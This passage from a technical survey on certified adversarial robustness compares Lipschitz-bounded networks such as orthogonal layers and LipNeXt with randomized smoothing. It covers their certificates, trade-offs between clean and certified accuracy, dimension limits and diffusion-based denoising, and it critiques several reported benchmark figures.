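A large margin certifies little unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 gives the image a margin of 10.2, but a change of length about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant is at most 1, has a margin of only 0.34 but certifies the image up to a distance of about 0.24. The ordinary network's margin falls by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. Even its exact constant could not be used to certify a distance greater than about 0.07.

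Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 100, so the certified radius stays the same. To increase the radius, training has to raise the ratio of the margin to the constant.

### Why orthogonal layers give tighter bounds

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, but the product of its layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to compute. If one layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, the two together can stretch it by at most a factor of 6.

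For ordinary networks, this product is usually far larger than the true constant. For example, a layer that doubles $x$ and halves $y$, followed by one that halves $x$ and doubles $y$, returns the original input. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the true constant of the pair is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1. Prach and Lampert (2022) explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that the layers' directions of greatest stretch typically don't line up from one layer to the next.

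Dividing every layer by its Lipschitz constant makes the bound equal to 1 but doesn't solve the problem. In the example, each pair of layers would then shrink every input to a quarter of its length, so ten pairs would shrink it, and the margins, about a millionfold. The gradients used in training also shrink, so the early layers hardly learn.

Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so it has no direction of greatest stretch that could be misaligned with another layer's. A stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants. The activations between the layers must also preserve lengths, which rules out the plain ReLU.

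Researchers have tried several ways to keep the weights orthogonal. Parseval networks, an early design, add a penalty to the loss, which brings the weights close to orthogonal but gives no strict guarantee. Most later designs store unconstrained numbers and compute an orthogonal matrix from them whenever the network runs, which takes extra compute during training.

As a shortcut, the almost-orthogonal layers of Prach and Lampert divide each column of the weights by a factor that depends on how much the columns overlap. If all columns are at right angles to each other, the result is exactly orthogonal. If two columns of length 1 are at 60 degrees to each other, the layer preserves length in one direction but shrinks vectors in the perpendicular direction to 58% of their length. Networks with overlapping columns therefore have smaller margins and a higher loss, so training moves the weights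 towards orthogonality by itself.

Estimating the constants instead of fixing them can lead to certificates that overstate a network's robustness. The usual method, the power method, approaches a layer's true constant from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a certified radius.

### What can a 1-Lipschitz network represent?

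Limiting a classifier's slope does not limit how complex its decision boundary can be. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with exactly the same decision boundary, and therefore the same accuracy and true robustness.

The divided network may have tiny certificates, but another 1-Lipschitz function with the same decision boundary has the largest certificates possible. For two classes, this function is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by $r$ changes its value by at most $r$, so it is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. Its certificate equals the true distance to the nearest input with a different label.

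Real networks can come close to such functions. Béthune and colleagues trained one to follow the fourth stage of a Koch snowflake, a curve with many corners. Another network reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. But neither experiment measured how many images the network could certify at a useful radius.

The choice of activation matters more than the limit on slope. The absolute value $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz, but the layers of the two-ReLU network that computed it earlier are not. The first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. A 1-Lipschitz layer has to output $(x/\sqrt{2},\, -x/\sqrt{2})$ instead. The layer that adds the two results must also divide by $\sqrt{2}$, so the final output is $|x|/2$, which halves the slope and any margin that depends on it. Anil and colleagues (2019) showed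 that no stack of 1-Lipschitz layers with ReLUs can represent the absolute value at full slope.

The GroupSort activation sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. With groups of two, it is often called MaxMin, and it turns $(x/\sqrt{2},\, -x/\sqrt{2})$ into $(|x|/\sqrt{2},\, -|x|/\sqrt{2})$. Subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly $|x|$.

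Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can also make up for the ReLU's zero slope on negative inputs. The combination $x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ equals $-|x|$, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues (2025) proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region.

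Anil and colleagues proved a similar result for GroupSort, but they limited the weights in the ℓ∞ norm, while most certified networks limit them in the ℓ2 norm. Prach and Lampert (2023) prove in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that under ℓ2 limits, MaxMin networks can't represent even a simple zigzag of one variable that rises, falls between −½ and ½, and rises again, always with a slope of 1 or −1. They propose an activation with three straight pieces that can represent every such function. They call it a competitive replacement for MaxMin in certified classification, which suggests that MaxMin networks lose little accuracy in practice from being unable to represent these zigzags.

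Both approximation theorems cover only networks with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no proof for networks with several outputs. But a certified classifier with ten classes doesn't need such a proof. The nearest-class classifier from earlier scores each class by minus the distance to it, and ten separate networks can each approximate one of these scores. A change of length $s$ moves each score by at most $s$ and the margin by at most $2s$, so half the margin is a valid certificate. If the classes lie at least $2r$ apart, every natural image has a margin of at least $2r$ and a certified radius of at least $r$, apart from the approximation error. As with interval bounds, the argument requires the complete set of natural images and gives no limit on how large the networks must be.

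### How the loss trades clean accuracy for margin

An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ if its margin $m$, the lead of the correct class, is larger than $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 36/255$, this threshold is about 0.2. The usual training loss does not depend on the threshold. For two classes, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-sm})$, where $s$ is a scale factor that most software sets to 1.

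The scale factor $s$ determines which images most influence training. Suppose the network classifies one image correctly by a margin of 0.34 and misclassifies another by the same margin. At $s = 1$, the correctly classified image influences the weights 71% as much as the misclassified one, so much of the training widens margins that are already wide enough. At $s = 32$, the correctly classified image has almost no influence, and training concentrates on mistakes. A larger scale factor therefore favours clean accuracy over large certified radii.

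An ordinary network can compensate for the factor by making its scores larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. Béthune and colleagues attribute the low accuracies in earlier work partly to the default setting. With a tuned loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images.

Papers often express the factor as a temperature that divides the scores, so a low temperature means a large $s$. Chiron and colleagues point out that allowing a larger Lipschitz constant has the same effect as increasing $s$, because a network with a constant of 32 is a 1-Lipschitz network with its scores multiplied by 32.

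A second setting, the offset, subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training. With an offset of 0.2, a correct class that leads by 0.1 is scored as if it trailed by 0.1, so training keeps increasing the lead until it is large enough for a certificate.

Later losses aim the push more precisely, as Brau and colleagues describe:

- GloRo adds an extra class for "not certified", whose score is the best rival's score plus $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. If "cat" scores 1.0 and "dog" 0.9, the extra class scores 1.1 at the usual radius and wins, so the image counts as an error. If "cat" scores 1.2, it beats the extra class and the image is certifiable.
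- EMMA makes the offset depend on the closest rival of each image, so a cat that resembles a dog needs a larger lead over "dog" than over "truck".
- Logit annealing reduces the push on images whose margin is already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

Training only to maximise margin can make a classifier very inaccurate. Suppose half of all cats lie at 0 on a line and half at 2, while a quarter of the dogs lie at 1 and the rest at 3. A zigzag score labels every animal correctly, each with a radius of 0.5. The straight line $2.5 - x$ mislabels the dogs at 1. But if radii count as positive for correct labels and negative for wrong ones, the straight line's average radius over the two classes is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the zigzag, so a loss that only maximises this average favours the straight line. Béthune and colleagues prove that the error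 of such a classifier can come arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes don't overlap.

### Measured trade-offs

Chiron and colleagues measured the tradeoff by training the same kind of network with different Lipschitz constants. The table also includes their method, LiST, which adjusts the constant during training. Attacks had an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and certified accuracy is for a radius of 36/255.

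| CIFAR-10 network | Clean (%) | After attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |
| Adversarially trained | 87.0 | 61.9 | – |
| Constant 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Constant 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| Constant 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| Constant 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| Constant 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

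Raising the constant from 1 to 4 improves all three accuracies, so the strictest setting lowers clean accuracy by 15 points without improving either of the others. Above 4, each point of clean accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of certified accuracy. Going from 4 to 16 gains 7.3 points of clean accuracy and loses 14.9 points of certified accuracy, or about two points lost for each point gained. Going from 16 to 32 gains only 1.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 16.4 points of certified accuracy.

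Much of the drop in certified accuracy at high Lipschitz constants occurs because the proof doesn't cover images on which the network still withstands attacks. The network with a constant of 128 labels 32.8% of images correctly after attacks of radius 0.5, so it must withstand attacks on at least that many at the smaller radius of 36/255, where the certificate covers only 0.8%. This can happen because a Lipschitz constant describes the steepest slope anywhere, and a network can be much flatter near a particular image. At a constant of 4, the figures show no such discrepancy.

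LiST chooses the constant by calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. After each pass through the training data, LiST lowers the constant if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the constant settled near 35 from starting points between 0.01 and 10. That value is reasonable for reliable confidence scores but poor for certification, and certified accuracy reaches 63.1% only with the added offset. The 34.5% figure without an offset is uncertain, because an ablation in the same paper gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting.

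Prach and Lampert, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, obtained an even wider range from one 1-Lipschitz architecture by changing one constant, $t$, in the loss. The loss divides the scores by their spread plus $t$. At $t = 0$ the size of the scores has no effect, so training does not push the margins wider, and the network reached 93.2% clean and 0.0% certified accuracy. At $t = 0.1$ small scores raise the loss, and the network reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. No value of $t$ gave high accuracy on both measures. The architecture can therefore match the clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18, and it loses about 16 points only when it is also trained for wide margins.

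The size of that loss can vary. LipNeXt comes within about 2 points of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 on clean accuracy, although the two networks have different designs. It certifies 73.2% of the images at the same radius without extra data.

### Underfitting or poor generalisation?

Lipschitz-bounded networks may lose accuracy because they can't fit their training images, in which case they need more capacity or better optimisation, or because they fit those images but don't generalise to new ones. Researchers have made both diagnoses. In their paper on activations, Prach and Lampert wrote that fitting the training data generally seems harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalising, and Hu and colleagues report that earlier models often underfit even CIFAR-100.

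Prach and Lampert later found the opposite on CIFAR-10. They trained two 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes through the data, without the usual random crops and flips, and with an offset of $\sqrt{2}$ to target a certified radius of 1. One, a plain network without convolutions, certified almost every training image at that radius, which is seven times the usual radius. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. The gap remains with random crops and flips. One of their convolutional networks certified 93% of training images at a radius of 36/255 but only 62% of test images.

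Differences in training explain most of the disagreement. Béthune and colleagues trained one network design with different scale factors. With a small factor, training and validation accuracy stayed close and levelled off early because the network underfitted. With a large factor, training accuracy rose but validation accuracy fell behind. The low clean and certified accuracy at a constant of 1 in the table above also looks like underfitting. A short run with heavy augmentation and a default loss will therefore leave a 1-Lipschitz network underfitted, while a long run with a demanding offset will fit the training images but do poorly on new ones.

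The evidence of robust overfitting comes from the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and Prach and Lampert caution that it shows only that the networks have enough capacity for the data available now. Hu and colleagues may still be right about harder datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 without additional images, poor generalisation is the larger problem, because a network that certifies 93% of its training images has little to gain from fitting them better.

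Theory gives some reason to expect Lipschitz-bounded networks to generalise, but not from training sets of realistic size. Béthune and colleagues prove that the training loss of 1-Lipschitz functions converges to the test loss as the training set grows, and argue that a suitable margin protects networks of any size from overfitting. The second argument requires a training set that is large compared with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For all possible images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, their lower bound on the VC dimension at a margin of 1 is above $10^{3000}$. Photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, but we can't tell from the theorem how much this helps.

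### LipNeXt: rotated weights and shifted pixels

Most certified Lipschitz networks before LipNeXt had at most 32 million parameters, partly because of the extra work of computing orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues removed much of that work by changing how training updates the weights.

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each weight, which makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt rotates the matrix instead. A rotation followed by another rotation is still a rotation, so the weights stay orthogonal without any penalty or conversion. The update is

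$$
X_{\text{new}} = X \exp(A),
$$

where $A$ is a matrix derived from the gradient whose entries change sign when it is flipped across its diagonal. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, it is simply a rotation by a small angle.

Matrix exponentials take a lot of compute, but large networks learn in small steps, for which the first few terms of the series are enough:

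$$
\exp(A) \approx I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 .
$$

For a rotation of 0.03 radians, or about 1.7 degrees, this approximation stretches lengths by one part in ten million. A thousand such steps would stretch them by about 0.01%. LipNeXt uses more terms for larger steps and, after each pass through the data, replaces every matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

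Hu and colleagues also adapted Lookahead, a method that steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to an earlier state. LipNeXt goes back to the earlier orthogonal matrix and applies half of the rotation accumulated since then. Averaging the entries of the two matrices doesn't work because it can shrink vectors. For example, the average of no rotation and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length, while applying half the rotation turns it 45 degrees and preserves its length.

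The second change concerns convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours and are the standard way for a network to detect spatial patterns. Most convolutions destroy information. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbour turns a pattern of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros, the same output as a blank image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of values across the image) preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The proof assumes that pixels shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

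LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. In each block, a fixed share of the channels, such as one eighth, moves one pixel in each of the four directions, and the rest stay in place. Learned orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shifts. A single block only connects neighbouring pixels, but a deep stack connects distant ones, as with ordinary convolutions. The shifts have no weights to learn and need very little computation. Convolutions that mix several channels can also preserve distances with richer kernels, but keeping them orthogonal takes much more work.

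These changes allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with one to two billion parameters. LipNeXt still learns by reducing an average loss over labelled examples, so in the terms used at the start, it changes the architecture and optimiser but not the learning principle. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt trains with reduced precision, so its guarantee depends on whether the arithmetic throughout training keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1.

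### Why attention is hard to certify

Current language models and many image classifiers are transformers, which rely on attention. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on the products of pairs of tokens.

These products make the slope unbounded. Take three tokens with one number each, $t$, $a$ and $-a$, and let attention weight them by the exponentials of their products with the first token. Near $t = 0$, the first token's new value changes by $(2a^2 + 1)/3$ per unit of change in $t$. That rate is 1 for $a = 1$, 67 for $a = 10$ and 6,667 for $a = 100$. No single constant bounds this rate for every $a$, so dot-product attention isn't Lipschitz. Pixel values have fixed limits, so the slope over real images is finite, but a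 bound that covers all of them can still be far too large for a useful certificate.

Brau and colleagues describe several fixes. One replaces the product of two tokens with the negative of their squared distance, which makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer compares only the directions of tokens. It also replaces the standard layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own spread and can amplify tiny differences without limit when that spread is close to zero. So far such designs have helped more with stable training than with certification. In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues say they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

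LipNeXt alternates between mixing positions and mixing channels, as recent transformer-like networks do, but it uses shifts instead of attention. Ordinary classifiers can use attention, so part of the accuracy gap between certified Lipschitz networks and the best ordinary ones may come from the lack of attention rather than from robustness itself.

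## What limits certificates from randomized smoothing?

Randomized smoothing works with any architecture, so it can certify classifiers that use attention. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, a smoothed classifier from 2022 certifies 54.3% of images, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. But each prediction needs many runs of the network, and the noise lowers accuracy. The method is also much weaker when an attacker may change every pixel.

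### From votes to a radius

Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a robustness guarantee for smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest guarantee that the votes allow. Their procedure certifies one image in five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and run an ordinary network, the base classifier, on the result.
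2. Do this 100 times and take the most common label, say "cat", as the candidate.
3. Do it 100,000 more times with fresh noise and count the votes for "cat". Reusing the first votes would favour whichever label happened to come out ahead.
4. Compute a lower limit $p$ on the true share of "cat" votes that holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If $p$ is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return "cat" with the certified radius

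$$
R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).
$$

A share $p$ of a bell curve lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above its centre. For $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28, so $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a radius of about 0.64.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". When an attacker changes the image, all the noisy copies shift by the same amount. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, $1.28\sigma$ from the image, with every "cat" copy on the near side and the other 10% beyond it. Moving the image by $1.28\sigma$ puts it on the boundary, where the votes split evenly. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement loses its "cat" majority sooner, so the label holds for every smaller change.

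They also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any change longer than the radius, some base classifier has the same vote shares at the original input but a different smoothed label after the change. A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate indicates. Suppose a base classifier labels points on a line "dog" between −0.66 and 0.66 and "cat" everywhere else. With $\sigma = 1$, an input at 0 gets about 51% "cat" votes, so its certified radius is only about 0.02. But moving the input in either direction only adds "cat" votes, so the smoothed label stays "cat" at any distance.

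### What sampling costs

Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, $p$ is less than 1, because a true share of 0.99993 would produce a unanimous vote once in a thousand tries. At $\sigma = 0.5$ this limits the radius to about 1.9, even for a network that gives every image the same label. More votes raise the limit very slowly, and a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

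Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per certificate on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using one consumer graphics card. At that speed, ImageNet's 50,000 test images would take about 64 days, so they certified 500. With a sample that small, chance alone can move a certified accuracy of 49% by about 4 points either way.

A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies, and with 100 it took 0.15 seconds. The system abstained whenever the leading label wasn't clearly ahead. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% over that range, because it would have got most of the images it had abstained on wrong.

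Abstention is a bigger problem under attack. The certificate guarantees that "cat" keeps its majority within the radius, but the majority may be tiny. An attacker who moves the image almost to the edge can leave "cat" with 50.1% of the vote. A few hundred copies are too few to distinguish that from a tie, so the system refuses to answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the lead stays clear. In the example with $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, requiring "cat" to keep at least 60% of the vote reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.51.

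### How noise trades clean accuracy for radius

To certify an image at radius $r$, the base classifier must classify at least a share $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies correctly. At a radius of 0.5, this share is 97.7% for $\sigma = 0.25$, 84.1% for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 69.1% for $\sigma = 1$. More noise lowers the required share but makes each copy harder to recognise.

The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. They trained a separate base classifier on noisy images for each $\sigma$.

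| σ | Clean | Certified at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. With $\sigma = 0.12$, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 0.46. Certifying a radius of 1.5 requires so much noise that clean accuracy is at best 66%. The network that certifies the most images at that radius labels fewer than half of clean images correctly.

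Noise causes part of this loss by hiding detail. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, over 40 times the radius of 0.64 that a 90% vote certifies.

Smoothing also moves the decision boundaries, even when the base classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" on either side. After smoothing with $\sigma = 1$, the cat region runs from about −0.93 to 0.93. At $\sigma = 1.4$ it is about half its original width, and above 1.48 it disappears, because most noisy copies of any cat input fall in the dog region.

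*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this effect for ball-shaped and cone-shaped regions. The certified radius first grows with $\sigma$, then falls to zero as the region vanishes, and its peak is lower in higher dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 disappears once $\sigma$ passes about 0.018. Real classes must extend much further in most directions, since the CIFAR-10 network above still classifies 47% of images correctly at $\sigma = 1$. But smoothing can still assign a small class's region to the classes around it, however well the base classifier is trained.

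### Why the average certified radius misleads

Researchers often summarise a row of such a table by the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can score arbitrarily high on this metric. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "cat" gets a radius of 7.6 on a tenth of the images at $\sigma = 2$ with 100,000 votes, so it scores 0.76. A useful classifier that is right on 70% of images, each with 90% of the vote at $\sigma = 0.5$, scores 0.45.

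The average radius also rises more when a model improves on images that are already easy. At $\sigma = 0.5$, raising the correct label's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38 to an image's radius, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.13. The number of votes the tester collects matters too, since at the same $\sigma$ an image with unanimous votes gets a radius of 1.2 with 1,000 votes and 1.9 with 100,000.

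Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods raise the average certified radius while consistently making classifiers less robust on hard images. By discarding hard training images and concentrating on easy ones, they matched the reported progress and set a record on CIFAR-10. They recommend reporting how the correct label's vote share is distributed across the test images. Reporting certified accuracy at stated radii alongside clean accuracy also avoids the worst of this problem.

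### What high dimensions rule out

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm better than the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and up to 12.2 on a 224-pixel ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values. With 100,000 votes, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 would require a $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white. Even on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy in the table above is at most 14% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which is still less than 1.74, while SortNet certifies 40.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

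Other noise distributions help for some norms, such as the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 4 from 14% to 25% by using uniform noise instead of Laplace noise. Adding a training term that encourages stable outputs raised it to 39%.

For ℓ∞, and every other ℓp norm with $p$ above 2, three results from 2020 suggest that changing the noise is not enough. In each, $d$ is the number of input values:

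- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, study noise drawn independently for each value. For a wide class of such noise, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution that certifies every possible base classifier. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the typical noise on nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, until it swamps the image.
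- Yang, Duan and colleagues also allow the noise to depend on the image. They prove that smoothing cannot achieve useful certified accuracy beyond a radius of order $d^{1/p-1/2}$ when the certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels. For ℓ∞ this is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is seven times smaller for a 224-pixel image than for a CIFAR-10 image.

The last result is the most direct, since large noise is only indirect evidence that a classifier must fail. It does not rule out certificates that use something besides the votes, and it does not apply to networks certified by other means.

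The limit also cannot apply to every task. A classifier can tell an all-black picture from an all-white one by average brightness alone, which makes it linear. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing certifies the exact distance to the boundary of a two-class linear classifier. Here that distance is $\sqrt{d}/2$, which covers any ℓ∞ change below 0.5 at any resolution. The noise is very large, but it averages out across the pixels.

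Photographs share this property to some extent. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise. An image with twice the width and height therefore tolerates twice the $\sigma$ and gets twice the certified ℓ2 radius, if its class survives the averaging. The ℓ2 length of a fixed ℓ∞ change also doubles, so the higher resolution doesn't make certification harder. The dimension results rule out smoothing as a general-purpose defence against large ℓ∞ changes, but they don't establish how much accuracy smoothing must lose on photographs.

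### Using more than the leading label's votes

Cohen and colleagues assume that every vote against the leading label goes to one rival, which is often nearly true. When it isn't, a certificate can count the runner-up's votes separately:

$$
R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).
$$

If "cat" has 45% of the vote and no other class has more than 5%, the simpler formula certifies nothing, while this one gives a radius of 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.5$. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the advantage is largest when heavy noise spreads the votes over many classes. Both formulas use only the votes, so the dimension limits still apply.

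Other certificates also use the rate at which the votes change as the image moves. In the earlier example on a line, the "cat" share barely changes near 0, which rules out the flat boundary that has to be assumed for the usual certificate. Li and colleagues rank these first-order certificates as the tightest of the smoothing methods they survey. Computing them takes more samples, because it requires estimating a slope as well as a share.

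Another option is to reduce the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects images onto a lower-dimensional space, which removes directions that carry little information about natural images but that an attack could use. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and proves an ℓ2 radius for the original image. Both methods depend on the class still being recognizable after the reduction, as in the averaging example.

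### Removing the noise before classifying

Randomized smoothing can use a classifier that hasn't learned to read noisy images. Salman and colleagues (2020) put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the two networks together serve as the base classifier. But their denoiser was weak, and the combination reached only 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

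In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model instead. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they are trained to predict clean images from noisy ones at many noise levels. The method finds the step whose noise matches $\sigma$, runs the model once and passes the result to the classifier. With a published diffusion model and a published classifier, and no further training of either, it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 to 71.1%.

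Running the diffusion model once to denoise an image works better than taking the usual series of random steps. At $\sigma = 1$, a single step returns a blurry but mostly faithful image, while repeated steps return a sharp one with invented details that may belong to another class. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids much of this problem. It raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images at $\sigma = 1$ from 35.8% to 53.8%, but each noisy copy needed 35 runs of the diffusion model instead of one.

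Diffusion models also become better denoisers by learning to remove many levels of noise, a harder and more general task than removing only one. Carlini and colleagues trained versions of the CIFAR-10 model on different ranges of noise and tested them at $\sigma = 0.5$. The classifier reached 60.1% accuracy with a model trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the standard full range.

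Some of the success comes from training the classifiers on larger image collections. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, a classifier trained with extra data reached 63.0% certified accuracy, and one trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.7%. After Carlini and colleagues briefly trained both on denoised images, the figures were 65.5% and 63.8%. This reduced the gap in certified accuracy from 7.3 points to 1.7, but clean accuracy still differed by 5.3 points.

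The same idea works for classifiers that learn from captions. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) puts a text-to-image model in front of CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and adapts the pair with a few generated pictures. It reports higher provable robustness than earlier methods that used the full training data.

### A 2026 hybrid

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with Lipschitz bounds. Its design, HyCAS, adds random filters and random attention noise to 1-Lipschitz convolutions, and certifies a radius equal to a quarter of the margin between the two highest average scores. The table compares its ImageNet results with the earlier ones. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, for the noise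 level with the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67 / 49 | 57 / 37 | 44 / 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 82.8 / 71.1 | 77.1 / 54.3 | 60.0 / 29.5 |
| HyCAS, 2026 | 72.3 / 55.6 | 69.2 / 41.1 | 69.2 / 24.8 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | – | 41.0 / 22.4 | – |

HyCAS improves on every method in its own comparison, but that comparison omits the 2022 diffusion results. On ImageNet, those results have higher certified accuracy at all three radii, though HyCAS keeps more clean accuracy at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, HyCAS is ahead only at radius 1, with 36.8% against 36.4%.

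Two problems make the HyCAS figures less certain. The comparison lists the method of Cohen and colleagues at 36.8% for radius 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.5$ on ImageNet, but they reported 46% for that setting and 37% at radius 1, so at least one baseline appears too low. The certificate also depends on the whole network having a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Dhar and colleagues prove this bound for each block and then extend it to any stack of blocks. But Lipschitz constants normally multiply when blocks are stacked, so the constant for ten blocks could reach 1,024. Unless another part of the design prevents this, the certified radius of a quarter of the margin is too large.

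### Smoothing against deterministic certificates

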